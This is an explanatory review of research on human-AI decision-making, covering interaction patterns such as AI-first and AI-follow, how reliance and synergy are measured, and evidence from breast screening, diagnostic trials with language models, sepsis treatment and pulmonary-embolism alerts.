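# What people do in human-AI decision-making besides accepting or rejecting recommendations

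## What does it mean for a person and an AI to decide together?

In human-AI decision-making, a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system both contribute to a choice, such as whether to grant a loan, which treatment to give or whether a post breaks a website's rules. In most arrangements researchers have studied, the AI proposes an answer and the person accepts or rejects it. People can do much more than this, as the example of reading a breast scan shows.

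Breast screening programmes X-ray women who have no symptoms and decide whether to call each one back for more tests. In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either finds them suspicious, both meet a head radiologist in a conference to decide whether to recall her. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed this process at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023, while radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use Vara MG, a commercial AI system.

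Vara MG tagged some scans as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. Such a tag is a recommendation, which is an answer to the decision that the AI proposes and the person may accept or reject. The arrangement is AI-first because the tag appears with the case from the start. The radiologist's job is to examine the scan knowing the AI's answer, and to override that answer (replace it with another) if it seems mistaken.

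The system's other feature, the "safety net", worked in the opposite order. The radiologist read the scan without further help. If the radiologist found nothing but the AI had rated the scan highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious region and prompted a second look. This is AI-follow, in which the AI's answer appears only after the person has given a first one. After an alert, the radiologist has to defend the first judgment or revise it.

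An AI can also take some of the cases. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) compares 13 studies, most of them simulations on past scans. In some, the AI replaces one of the two radiologists, usually with a human arbiter for disagreements. In others, the AI's score determines how many radiologists read a scan, and the lowest-scoring scans may get no human reader. Radiologists then see fewer scans, and a larger share of them are difficult. Routing means using a rule to send each case, or each part of a case, to the person or the AI. Deferral means the AI passes a case to a person because the person is likely to do better. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that clinics in the United States and Hungary and the screening programme of the Danish Capital Region already use AI.

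The radiologist and the AI could also handle the same scan in two other ways. The AI could prompt the radiologist to describe a lump's outline and density, then compute its answer from the replies. Or the radiologist could redraw a region that the AI had outlined badly. The AI would then recompute its score, or its developers would use the correction to retrain it.

### Augmentation and synergy

Whether deciding with an AI helps depends on the comparison. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two tests. Augmentation means that the person with the AI does better than the person alone. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means that the two together do better than either one alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) applies both tests to experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images.

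Suppose a radiologist working alone judges 80 of 100 scans correctly, the AI alone judges 90 correctly, and the two together judge 85 correctly. The pair shows augmentation because it does better than the radiologist alone, but not synergy, because it does worse than the AI alone. When the person is more accurate than the AI, the two tests are the same, because both compare the pair with the person alone. An experiment that doesn't measure the AI alone can establish augmentation but not synergy.

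Vaccaro and colleagues point out that augmentation matters where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If a radiologist must sign the report anyway, the AI is useful if it helps the radiologist do better. When a person and an AI don't have to work together, the test for combining them is synergy, because without it, it would be simpler to use whichever does better alone.

How much synergy is possible depends on how much the AI's and the radiologist's errors overlap. In the example, the AI errs on 10 of the 100 scans and the radiologist on 20. If the radiologist also errs on the 10 scans the AI gets wrong, a radiologist who chose perfectly between the two answers would get 90 scans right, the same as the AI alone. If they never err on the same scan, choosing perfectly would get all 100 right. Choosing between the answers can't correct a scan that both got wrong, so somebody has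 to bring in something that neither answer contained, such as further evidence or a better model.

### Relying too much and too little

A person choosing between answers can make two kinds of mistake with an AI's advice. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is ignoring it when it is right. Researchers don't all count these mistakes the same way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured reliance. Ten compared only the final decision with the AI's advice, so any final agreement with a wrong AI counted as overreliance. Another ten also took account of what the person had thought beforehand. The remaining two classified the AI's influence on the person as beneficial or detrimental.

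The difference shows when a radiologist and an AI both miss the same tumour independently. On the first way of counting, the radiologist has overrelied on the AI, although the AI changed nothing. To exclude such cases a researcher needs the person's first answer, which an AI-follow design records and an AI-first design does not. With it, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) separates four outcomes for cases in which exactly one party starts out right:

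| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Person's final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance (incorrect self-reliance) |

This explains why 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used AI-follow designs. It also means that overreliance rates from different experiments may not be comparable. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, counts overreliance only when a person who was right adopted a wrong suggestion. A rate calculated over all wrong suggestions has a different denominator.

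People could avoid both errors more easily if they knew which of the AI's answers to doubt, so many systems display a confidence figure. The figure is useful only if it has good calibration, meaning that stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Answers given with 80% confidence, for example, should be right 80% of the time. A well-calibrated AI can still often be wrong, and its confidence figures can still be unhelpful. If it attached 60% confidence to every answer and was right 60% of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its figures would not help people tell which answers were wrong. People's own confidence can also be well or poorly calibrated, and they can hardly improve it without outcome feedback, which means learning after each case what the right answer was. A radiologist who recalls a woman for further tests may learn the biopsy result within weeks, but may not learn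 of a missed cancer for years, if ever.

### Seven patterns of interaction

*Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (Gomez et al., 2025) gives the fullest count of what people do in these experiments. Gomez and colleagues searched five databases for studies from 2013 to June 2023 in which people made complete decisions with AI help, excluded robots and games, and kept 105 papers. They broke each experiment into elementary actions, such as predicting, requesting, modifying and delegating, and recorded who did what in which order. Some experiments contained more than one sequence of actions, so the papers gave 131 sequences, among which seven patterns recurred.

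| Pattern | What the person does | Example | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first | Decides with the AI's answer in view | Predicts whether a student will pass, next to the AI's prediction and its confidence | 67 |
| AI-follow | Answers, sees the AI's answer, then answers again | Predicts how a speed date turned out | 28 |
| Request-driven | Asks the AI for an answer or for supporting information | Looks for a house and may ask the AI to find one | 25 |
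| Secondary assistance | Works out what related information means for the decision | Reads the AI's risk estimate for a borrower and decides whether to invest | 16 |
| User adjustments | Changes the AI's inputs or corrects its outputs | Alters a defendant's details and watches the predicted risk of reoffending change | 9 |
| Delegation | Hands a decision to the AI, or receives one from it | Buys shares directly or gives the AI part of the money to invest | 9 |
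| AI-guided dialogue | Answers the AI's questions until it proposes an answer | Describes a bird's features, then checks the category the AI suggests | 6 |

The counts add up to 160, not 131, because the patterns can overlap. In ten of the AI-first sequences, for example, users also controlled when the help appeared, so those sequences also include a request. Vara MG would count as both AI-first, for its "normal" tag, and AI-follow, for its safety net.

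Some of the labels overstate how much control users had. In fourteen sequences users requested the AI's solution, but the request was optional in only three. Of the nine sequences with user adjustments, five let people change something and see the AI's output change in response, while the other four collected feedback for improving the model later. The boundaries between categories are also sometimes unclear. Gomez and colleagues count as secondary assistance a system that labels a patient's risk of gestational diabetes "low" or "high", which nearly answers the clinician's question. There is also no separate pattern for one arrangement that will matter a good deal, in which the person and the AI answer separately and a formula averages their answers. It is in a residual group with experiments that involve a third party or a continuous stream of decisions.

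The counts describe what researchers chose to build and are weak evidence of what hospitals or banks use. In 39 of the 105 papers, scripted outputs or a hidden person stood in for a working AI. People without special expertise did most of the tasks. Gomez and colleagues also note that most experiments end at the decision, before the person who made it can experience its consequences.

The search ended in June 2023, when few experiments had yet used large language models, the systems that read and write ordinary text. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) covers 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 and identifies 17 roles for the language model. Several are familiar, such as predicting, explaining a prediction or offering a second opinion. Others have no clear equivalent among the seven patterns. A model may argue against the majority in a group, help the group reach a consensus, break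 a decision into steps, or turn a manager's description of a problem into equations for other software to solve. In one role, the model is instructed not to give a definite answer. These roles describe what the AI does, which does not always determine what the person does. The paper also includes systems that no user had tried, provided the designers meant a person to review the output.

*Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026) describes AI as a peer, a coach or a "provocateur" that challenges assumptions, and allows it to switch roles during a task as the situation changes. The paper also distinguishes proactive systems, which raise concerns unasked, from reactive ones, which wait for a question.

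### Five types of team

All of these schemes track the exchange of information between a person and an AI. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, start from the psychology of human teams instead. They coded the studies in 53 experimental papers with human-AI teams in their titles or keywords on four main traits: how much each member's work depends on the others', whether members could swap roles, who leads, and how messages pass between members. Five combinations of traits occurred at least three times.

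- **AI assistant** (18 studies). One AI advises one person, who decides. In one study the AI suggests a dog's breed from a photograph and the person gives the final answer.
- **Ad hoc dependency** (11 studies). Three or more members with different skills work at the same time and share the lead. On a simulated reconnaissance flight, an AI navigates while one person flies the aircraft and another takes the photographs.
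- **Ad hoc forced dependency** (6 studies). One person leads one AI, and neither can finish alone. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, each controls only some of the steps in preparing a dish.
- **Paired equanimity** (4 studies). One person and one AI do the same job as equals, for example passing the ball and shooting in the car-football game *Rocket League*.
- **Group equanimity** (3 studies). Three or more members share one job, such as a quiz in which everyone answers first and the group then agrees on a reply.

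Unlike the seven patterns, the types record whether the person needs the AI and who leads. A person classifying dogs could do the whole task without the AI, but the cook in *Overcooked* could not, so "the person alone" is a sensible baseline in the first case and hardly exists in the second. In the AI-first pattern the person has the last word by definition, while in *Rocket League* whoever has the ball leads for the moment. The types can also describe groups. The types and the patterns differ partly because of their samples, since Gomez and colleagues excluded games, which Hughes and Habli found to be the most common application.

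Hughes and Habli conclude that a finding about one type of human-AI team is unlikely to apply to another that shares almost none of its traits. For example, a lesson about sharing the lead in *Rocket League* is of little use to a radiologist who always makes the decision. The warning is reasonable, but they based it on a comparison of designs and did not test whether the same intervention produces different results in different types of team. One researcher also did all the coding, using categories that psychologists had devised for people. Hughes and Habli doubt that every study in the sample concerns a team. If a team requires an AI that is more than a tool and has abilities of its own, 25 of the studies don't qualify, including all those of AI assistants. They also found no studies in which members contribute separately without interacting, as when two independent judgments are averaged.

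### Judging an answer and supplying part of it

Scales of autonomy and agency offer another way to sort systems, by how much the AI does without a person. For the quality of decisions, though, the main distinction is simpler. The person either judges a finished answer or supplies something it needs, which may be part of the answer, its inputs, or the training of the model that produces it.

Most measures of reliance are based on the first situation. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces them to research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides what to do with the advice. In that setup, it is natural to count how often the judge accepts or rejects the advice. AI-first and AI-follow interactions fit this setup, and together they make up 95 of the 160 instances that Gomez and colleagues recorded. In AI-follow interactions,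 the user forms an independent answer but still influences the outcome by judging the AI's answer.

Other ways of working with an AI don't fit the accept-or-reject model well. If an AI defers half of the scans to a radiologist, the radiologist has no recommendation to accept or reject for those scans. A radiologist who corrects outlines used to retrain the AI affects thousands of later scans without deciding any of them. And if a radiologist tells the AI that a ragged lump is smooth, and the AI then calls it harmless, measuring how often the radiologist accepts the AI's conclusions would not reveal that the radiologist introduced the error. A researcher would need to check whether the description was right and whether the AI could have got it from the image without asking.

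## How good are decisions when people only accept or reject what the AI recommends?

Researchers have most often tested having people judge an AI's finished answer, which on average has produced augmentation without synergy. The main evidence is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which statistically pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported three scores on the same task: the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, containing 106 experiments. These yielded 370 effect sizes because many experiments had several conditions or measures. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

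The experiments measured performance in different units, such as accuracy, error or quality. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore converted every result to Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of the spread in individual scores:

g = J × (average with the AI − average of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary across participants. J is a correction slightly below 1, needed because the plain ratio is a little too large in small samples. The baseline is the person alone for augmentation, and the better of the person and the AI for synergy. Suppose the better of the two gets 80% of cases right, the pair gets 77%, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 13 points. The pair scores 3 points lower, which is 23% of 13, so g for synergy is about −0.23.

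The pooled results were as follows.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all experiments | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy, person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy, AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
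| Synergy, subtasks assigned in advance | 0.22 | −0.42 to 0.87 |

If individual scores had the 13-point spread of the example, the average pair would score about eight points higher than the unaided person and three points lower than the better of the person and the AI working alone. The synergy result is stable, staying between −0.28 and −0.19 when any one effect size, experiment or paper is left out. The augmentation result is less secure, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments in which the AI helped people were more likely to be published, and they did not correct for this. They found no such signs for synergy.

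The average is also a poor forecast for any particular system. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the synergy results, and the rest reflects real differences between experiments. One such difference is whether participants choose from a fixed set of options (a decision task) or produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image (a creation task). The result for creation tasks rests on only 34 effect sizes, so it is not significantly different from zero, but it is significantly better than the result for decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in, which an AI can take over while the person supplies the idea. But in most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

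They also suggest that decisions might improve if the AI did only the parts it is clearly better at. Just three of the 106 experiments assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance. The average for those three is positive, but the interval is wide enough to include both a sizeable loss and a large gain.

Many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy. In radiology or bail decisions, a few rare errors can do far more harm than all the others, so a person who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they catch those errors. The meta-analysis can't detect this kind of benefit.

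### When the person is better, and when the AI is

The largest difference in the table is between cases where people do better alone and cases where the AI does. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), who used the same design, interface and pool of participants for several tasks. In one task people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and in another they classified photographs of birds. The AI was right 73% of the time in both.

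| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together | Change from person alone | Change from the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

On the bird task, people and the AI together did better than either alone, but on the review task, participants would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for judging whether the AI is wrong.

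The hypothesis is plausible, but part of the pattern follows from the choice of baseline. Synergy and augmentation are the same when the person is better alone, so the 0.46 in the first table is also the amount by which the AI helped those people. The AI helped people more where it was better alone, with an augmentation effect of 0.74. The hotel and bird results show the same pattern, with people gaining 14 points on the reviews and only 9 on the birds. People therefore gained more from an AI that was better than they were, but they still did worse than the AI alone because their overrides introduced more errors than they corrected.

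### Would people do better if they could learn?

Designers have often tried to help people decide whether to accept the AI's recommendation by showing its confidence or an explanation of its answer. In the meta-analysis, neither made a significant difference. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the experiments gave participants no chance to learn how useful this information was.

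The typical study in the 74 papers had few of the features that help people learn. It had a single session with a median of 30 cases, no practice and no outcome feedback. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed over time. The other seven reported an average over all cases, which combines people's first attempts with later ones, when they may have learned from the feedback.

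Berger and colleagues then used a Bayesian analysis to compare synergy with and without feedback. Each 95% credible interval in the analysis is the range that probably contains the true value.

| Conditions | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
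| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The last two rows are the most interesting. Suppose an AI that classifies birds highlights the part of the photograph it relied on. Participants who never learn the right answers see only that the AI has a reason, which may make a wrong answer more convincing. With feedback on the right answers, they may notice that the AI tends to be wrong when it highlights the branch instead of the bird. Feedback made no clear difference when the AI gave no explanations.

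This is still weak evidence for a benefit. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero and is based on 24 effect sizes. The estimated difference between explanations with and without feedback is 0.60, but its interval runs from 0 to 0.94. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the comparison is between experiments with different tasks and participants, and Berger and colleagues call it correlational. The direction of the results held when they accounted for each characteristic that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, one at a time. That makes some alternative explanations less likely, but a difference that nobody recorded could still be responsible. An experiment that randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not would provide much stronger evidence.

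Even if feedback does help, many workplaces, breast screening among them, can't supply it as promptly as an experiment can.

### Could participants have found the right answer?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if a perfectly rational participant with the same information could have worked out the best choice. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions in 39 of them, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best choice in at least one condition.

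The standard for judging these decisions comes from statistical decision theory. A decision problem has an uncertain state of the world, a signal about that state, a set of possible actions, and a scoring rule that assigns a value to each action in each state. A rational person starts with a prior, the probability of each state before seeing the signal, and uses the signal to update it. The best action is the one with the highest expected score under the updated probabilities, though it may still turn out badly. For example, taking an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain is not a mistake, even if the day stays dry.

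Hullman and colleagues use the example of booking a flight that may be delayed. Booking scores 0.5 if the flight is on time and −1 if it is late. Not booking scores −0.5 if the flight is on time and 0.8 if it is late. If the probability of a delay is p, the expected scores are:

- booking: 0.5(1 − p) − p = 0.5 − 1.5p
- not booking: −0.5(1 − p) + 0.8p = −0.5 + 1.3p

The two are equal when p is 1/2.8, or about 36%, so a rational person books only when a delay is less likely than that. Suppose a well-calibrated AI predicts with 60% confidence that the flight will be on time. The chance of a delay is 40%, so the right choice is not to book, even though the flight will probably be on time. A participant who doesn't know the scoring rule can't work this out. A researcher who only counts agreement with the AI would record the best choice as underreliance whenever the flight was on time.

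Their second version of the study looks much more like a typical experiment. Participants start with $10 and lose 50 cents for each wrong decision on 20 flights. They see each flight's details, the AI's prediction and its confidence, and they know the AI is right 80% of the time. Some also see an explanation of the prediction. Nobody tells the participants how common delays are, and they get no feedback. The researchers find that people who saw explanations followed wrong predictions more often, and conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

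Hullman and colleagues reply that these participants couldn't have known when to follow the AI, because the confidence figure didn't show how reliable each kind of prediction was. For example, if the AI made equal numbers of "on time" and "delayed" predictions, and was right in 80% of the "on time" ones and 40% of the "delayed" ones, it would be right 60% of the time overall. A displayed confidence of 60% would be accurate on average, but participants should do the opposite of what the AI predicted whenever it predicted a delay. They couldn't learn this from the screen, so they would have to guess, and different people would guess differently.

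If participants do have the necessary information, researchers can look for where they go wrong. People may start with mistaken beliefs about how common delays are, misread the display, update their beliefs badly, or hold sound beliefs and still choose the wrong action. Each mistake needs a different remedy. A clearer display helps someone who misread the confidence figure, but not someone who ignores the consequences of a late flight.

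The objection affects how we explain the meta-analysis's results more than the results themselves. If a person and an AI together scored 69% and the AI alone scored 73%, the pair did worse, regardless of what the participants knew. But they may have done worse only because they lacked information that a better system or more experience with the AI would have given them, so the result doesn't show that people can't use an AI well. Berger and colleagues cite the critique for this reason and note that it covers some of the same studies.

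### Physicians with a language model

Professionals working on realistic cases know far more about their task than most participants in these experiments. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 physicians in the United States in November and December 2023. They randomly assigned half to use ChatGPT Plus, running GPT-4, alongside their usual reference works and search engines. The other half had only their usual resources.

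Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose the likeliest and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the whole chain of reasoning. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, with an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, given a prompt the researchers had developed, had a median score of 92%. Goh and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, though the interval was wide, from 2 to 30, because there were only six cases.

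Access to GPT-4 did not clearly improve the physicians' scores in the trial, and those who had it scored well below GPT-4 alone. The trial did not strictly test accepting or rejecting recommendations, because the physicians chose whether to use the model and what to ask it. They had no training in how to question it, and 14 of the 50 had used a language model at most once. Better questions might have produced better answers, and the physicians may also have held on to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the trial tested neither explanation, and that the interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. The result also led other researchers to design a trial of more structured ways of working with AI, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025).

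GPT-4 is now an old model. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the same six cases to o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Its median score was 97%, but there were too few cases, and GPT-4's score was already too high, to show whether o1-preview was better. The interval for the difference runs from −19 to 28 points. On five other cases, about managing patients' treatment, o1-preview was clearly better. Its median was 86%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 alone, 41% for physicians with GPT-4 and 34% for physicians with conventional resources. The physicians using GPT-4 did about as well on these cases as GPT-4 alone, so physicians using a model don't always score far below it.

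Brodeur and colleagues' study, published in *Science* in April 2026, also compared the full o1 model with two experienced physicians on 79 real cases from a Boston emergency department. At the first assessment, when the least information was available, o1 found the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 66% of cases, against 54% and 48% for the physicians. By the time patients were admitted to a ward or intensive care, o1 did so in 80% of cases and the physicians in 76% and 68%. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning, objected to the press release's claim that the AI had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. The task was to give a second opinion on a diagnosis from written records, not to manage a patient in real time. No physician in the study worked with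 o1, so the study measured how much help o1 could offer but didn't test how much of it physicians would accept.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 clinicians, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, diagnosed a set of difficult kidney cases. Those in the AI group gave up to three diagnoses, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise their list. This AI-follow design is much closer to accepting or rejecting a recommendation than the open-ended chat in the earlier trial. Clinicians without AI listed the right diagnosis in 37.2% of cases, compared with 57.5% for clinicians with AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

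Clinicians were much more accurate with the AI's help than without it, but they fell short of the AI alone by just as much. Bentegeac and colleagues recorded the clinicians' first answers and could therefore trace this shortfall almost entirely to underreliance. In 178 cases, the clinician's first list of diagnoses was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The clinician adopted the right diagnosis in 85 of these cases and left it out in the other 93. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

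Two features of the trial probably make the AI's contribution look larger than it was. The clinicians without the AI had no other reference sources, unlike the physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues. And the AI group's first answers were right in only 25.4% of cases, well below the rate in the unaided group, perhaps because people tried less hard knowing that help was coming. The 20-point difference between the two groups is therefore a fairer estimate of the gain than the 32-point difference between the AI group's first and final answers.

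### Taking up part of a recommendation

Many professional decisions have several parts, and a person can accept only some parts of a recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive-care clinicians decide how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians received advice from the AI Clinician, a model that learns from past patients' records which treatments were associated with survival. It sorts patients into 750 states and recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

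Each clinician thought aloud while deciding on four real patients from past records, one without the AI and three with it. Sivaraman and colleagues deliberately chose moments when the model's advice differed from what most clinicians had done. From the recordings they identified four kinds of behaviour:

- Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout.
- Three followed it completely in some cases and rejected it in others.
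- Two accepted at least part of it every time.
- Twelve, the largest group, negotiated. They weighed the parts of a recommendation separately and took up some of them.

Some negotiators accepted the fluids but not the vasopressors. Others agreed with the treatment but changed the dose. One clinician had no objection to a small dose of a vasopressor but would have started with fluids and added the drug only if the patient had not responded within a couple of hours. An experiment with only "accept" and "reject" buttons would have forced that clinician to misreport the decision and left out the reason for it, which was to see how the patient responded before committing to the drug.

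Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would next examine the patient at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. The AI did not have the results of such examinations. Some of its advice also fitted badly with clinical practice, such as giving as little as 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her".

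Overall, clinicians chose the same combination as the AI in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice, against 33% when they did not. We can't tell whether this was too much agreement or too little, because nobody knows the best treatment for an individual patient with sepsis, and critics have questioned how researchers evaluate the AI Clinician. The study is good evidence of how clinicians use a recommendation, but it does not show whether negotiating leads to better treatment.

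### Five years of flags for blood clots

In hospitals, people work with the same AI for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies a commercial AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Eight sites of one American hospital system introduced it between August 2019 and July 2022. The full data include the years before its introduction and cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. When the AI finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert with the suspicious region marked. When it finds none, it shows a grey indicator.

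Radiologists agreed with the AI on 96.7% of all scans. They agreed with 84% of its positive flags and 97% of its negative results. Only about one scan in ten shows a clot, so a radiologist who never looked at the AI's output would still agree with most of its negative results, and the difference does not mean that radiologists trusted those results more.

In the first year after the AI system arrived, radiologists rejected 30% of its positive flags. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then levelled off. Radiologists may have learned from later tests and patients' progress that the flags were usually right, or they may have developed automation bias, deferring to the machine without checking it. Both would produce the same fall in rejections, so Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which happened.

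Agreement with the AI also varied widely between radiologists. Even after five years, some accepted nearly every flag and others rejected half of them. Among those who disagreed most, the rejection rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose again to about 50%. Years of experience were not clearly related to agreement. Radiologists who looked closely at a moderate share of the alerts agreed with the AI most often, at 91%, compared with 81% for those who looked closely at very few or very many. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists disagree because they bypass the AI and others because they check it thoroughly.

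The share of scans on which radiologists diagnosed a clot stayed at about 10%, and patients' death rates hardly changed. The average radiologist read nearly twice as many scans a month as before, though staffing changes could account for some of that increase. These results don't establish augmentation or synergy, because the researchers had no independent record of which scans showed a clot and no initial diagnosis from the radiologist before the AI's result appeared.

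*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, describes 102,059 online primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time and its top suggestion 60.9%. Because the clinicians could see the list when they chose, their choices aren't an independent check on whether the AI was right.

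## What can a person add when the AI is often more accurate?

A person who can override an AI changes its results in two ways, by repairing some of its errors and by spoiling some of its right answers. Suppose the AI alone is right in a share a of cases. If the person repairs a share r of the AI's errors and spoils a share b of its right answers, then

joint accuracy = a + (1 − a)r − ab

The person therefore helps only if the repairs, (1 − a)r, outnumber the spoiled answers, ab. Rearranged, the condition is

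r/b > a/(1 − a)

For a person's overrides to raise accuracy, r/b must exceed 4 when the AI is right 80% of the time and 19 when it is right 95% of the time. Someone who overrides at random in a yes-or-no decision corrects the AI's wrong answers at the same rate as they spoil its right ones, so r/b is 1, and any AI that is right more than half the time would be more accurate without them.

Take 100 cases and a person who repairs 40% of the AI's errors and spoils 5% of its right answers.

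| | AI right in 80 cases | AI right in 95 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors repaired | 8 of 20 | 2 of 5 |
| Right answers spoiled | 4 of 80 | 4.75 of 95 |
| Joint result | 84 right | 92.25 right |

The person overrides equally well in both columns, but the net result is four more right answers with the weaker AI and nearly three fewer with the stronger one. To break even with the stronger AI while still correcting 40% of its errors, the person could spoil no more than about 2% of its right answers.

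As in the breast-scan example, even a perfect choice between the two answers can correct only the AI errors that the person doesn't share. If the person, working alone, would be right in 12 of the 20 cases that the weaker AI gets wrong, the pair can get at most 92 cases out of 100 right. The person's overall accuracy doesn't affect this limit, so someone who is right in 60 cases out of 100 can add as much as someone who is right in 85, if both are right in the same number of those 20 cases. The stronger AI gets only five cases wrong, so even a perfect partner could add no more than five points.

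The formula also gives minimum rates for the hotel-review and bird experiments described earlier, where the AI was right 73% of the time and the required ratio was 2.7. People reached 90% accuracy on the birds, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. They fell to 69% on the reviews, so they must have changed at least 5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

The calculations above count every error equally. If correcting one wrong answer is worth as much as avoiding spoiling five right ones, the share of wrong answers a person corrects with a 95%-accurate AI must be at least 3.8 times the share of right answers they spoil, rather than 19 times.

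### Information that the AI doesn't have

A person can correct more of the AI's errors if they have information the AI lacks, such as what a patient has just told them. Even with the same information, the person and the AI may make different kinds of error. A radiologist might recognise that a shadow comes from a fold of skin, yet overlook a faint mark that the AI detects. But neither advantage helps much unless the person can tell which cases it applies to, because otherwise they will also replace more of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones.

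Comparing accuracy is a poor way to find out whether experts have such information. An expert may notice something important that no database records and still do worse than the algorithm, because they weigh everything else crudely. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) therefore devised a test that doesn't require the expert to be more accurate. They applied it to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the gut between 2014 and 2018. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a simple risk score from 2000 that adds up points for nine characteristics, including blood test results and blood pressure.

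The test used 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine characteristics. In 44 of these pairs, the doctors had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two turned out to need hospital care. If the doctors knew nothing relevant beyond the nine characteristics, they would be expected to have admitted the right patient in about half of the 44 pairs. They had done so in 42. Alur and colleagues then randomly swapped the decisions within pairs 1,000 times and counted how often the swapped decisions did as well as the real ones, which put the probability of doing this well by chance below 0.001.

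Yet the doctors were less accurate than the score. They made the right decision for 55% of patients, while admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right for 60%. That rule would also have admitted almost as many of the patients who needed care (98%, compared with the doctors' 99%). The doctors' extra information may have included whether a patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't part of the score.

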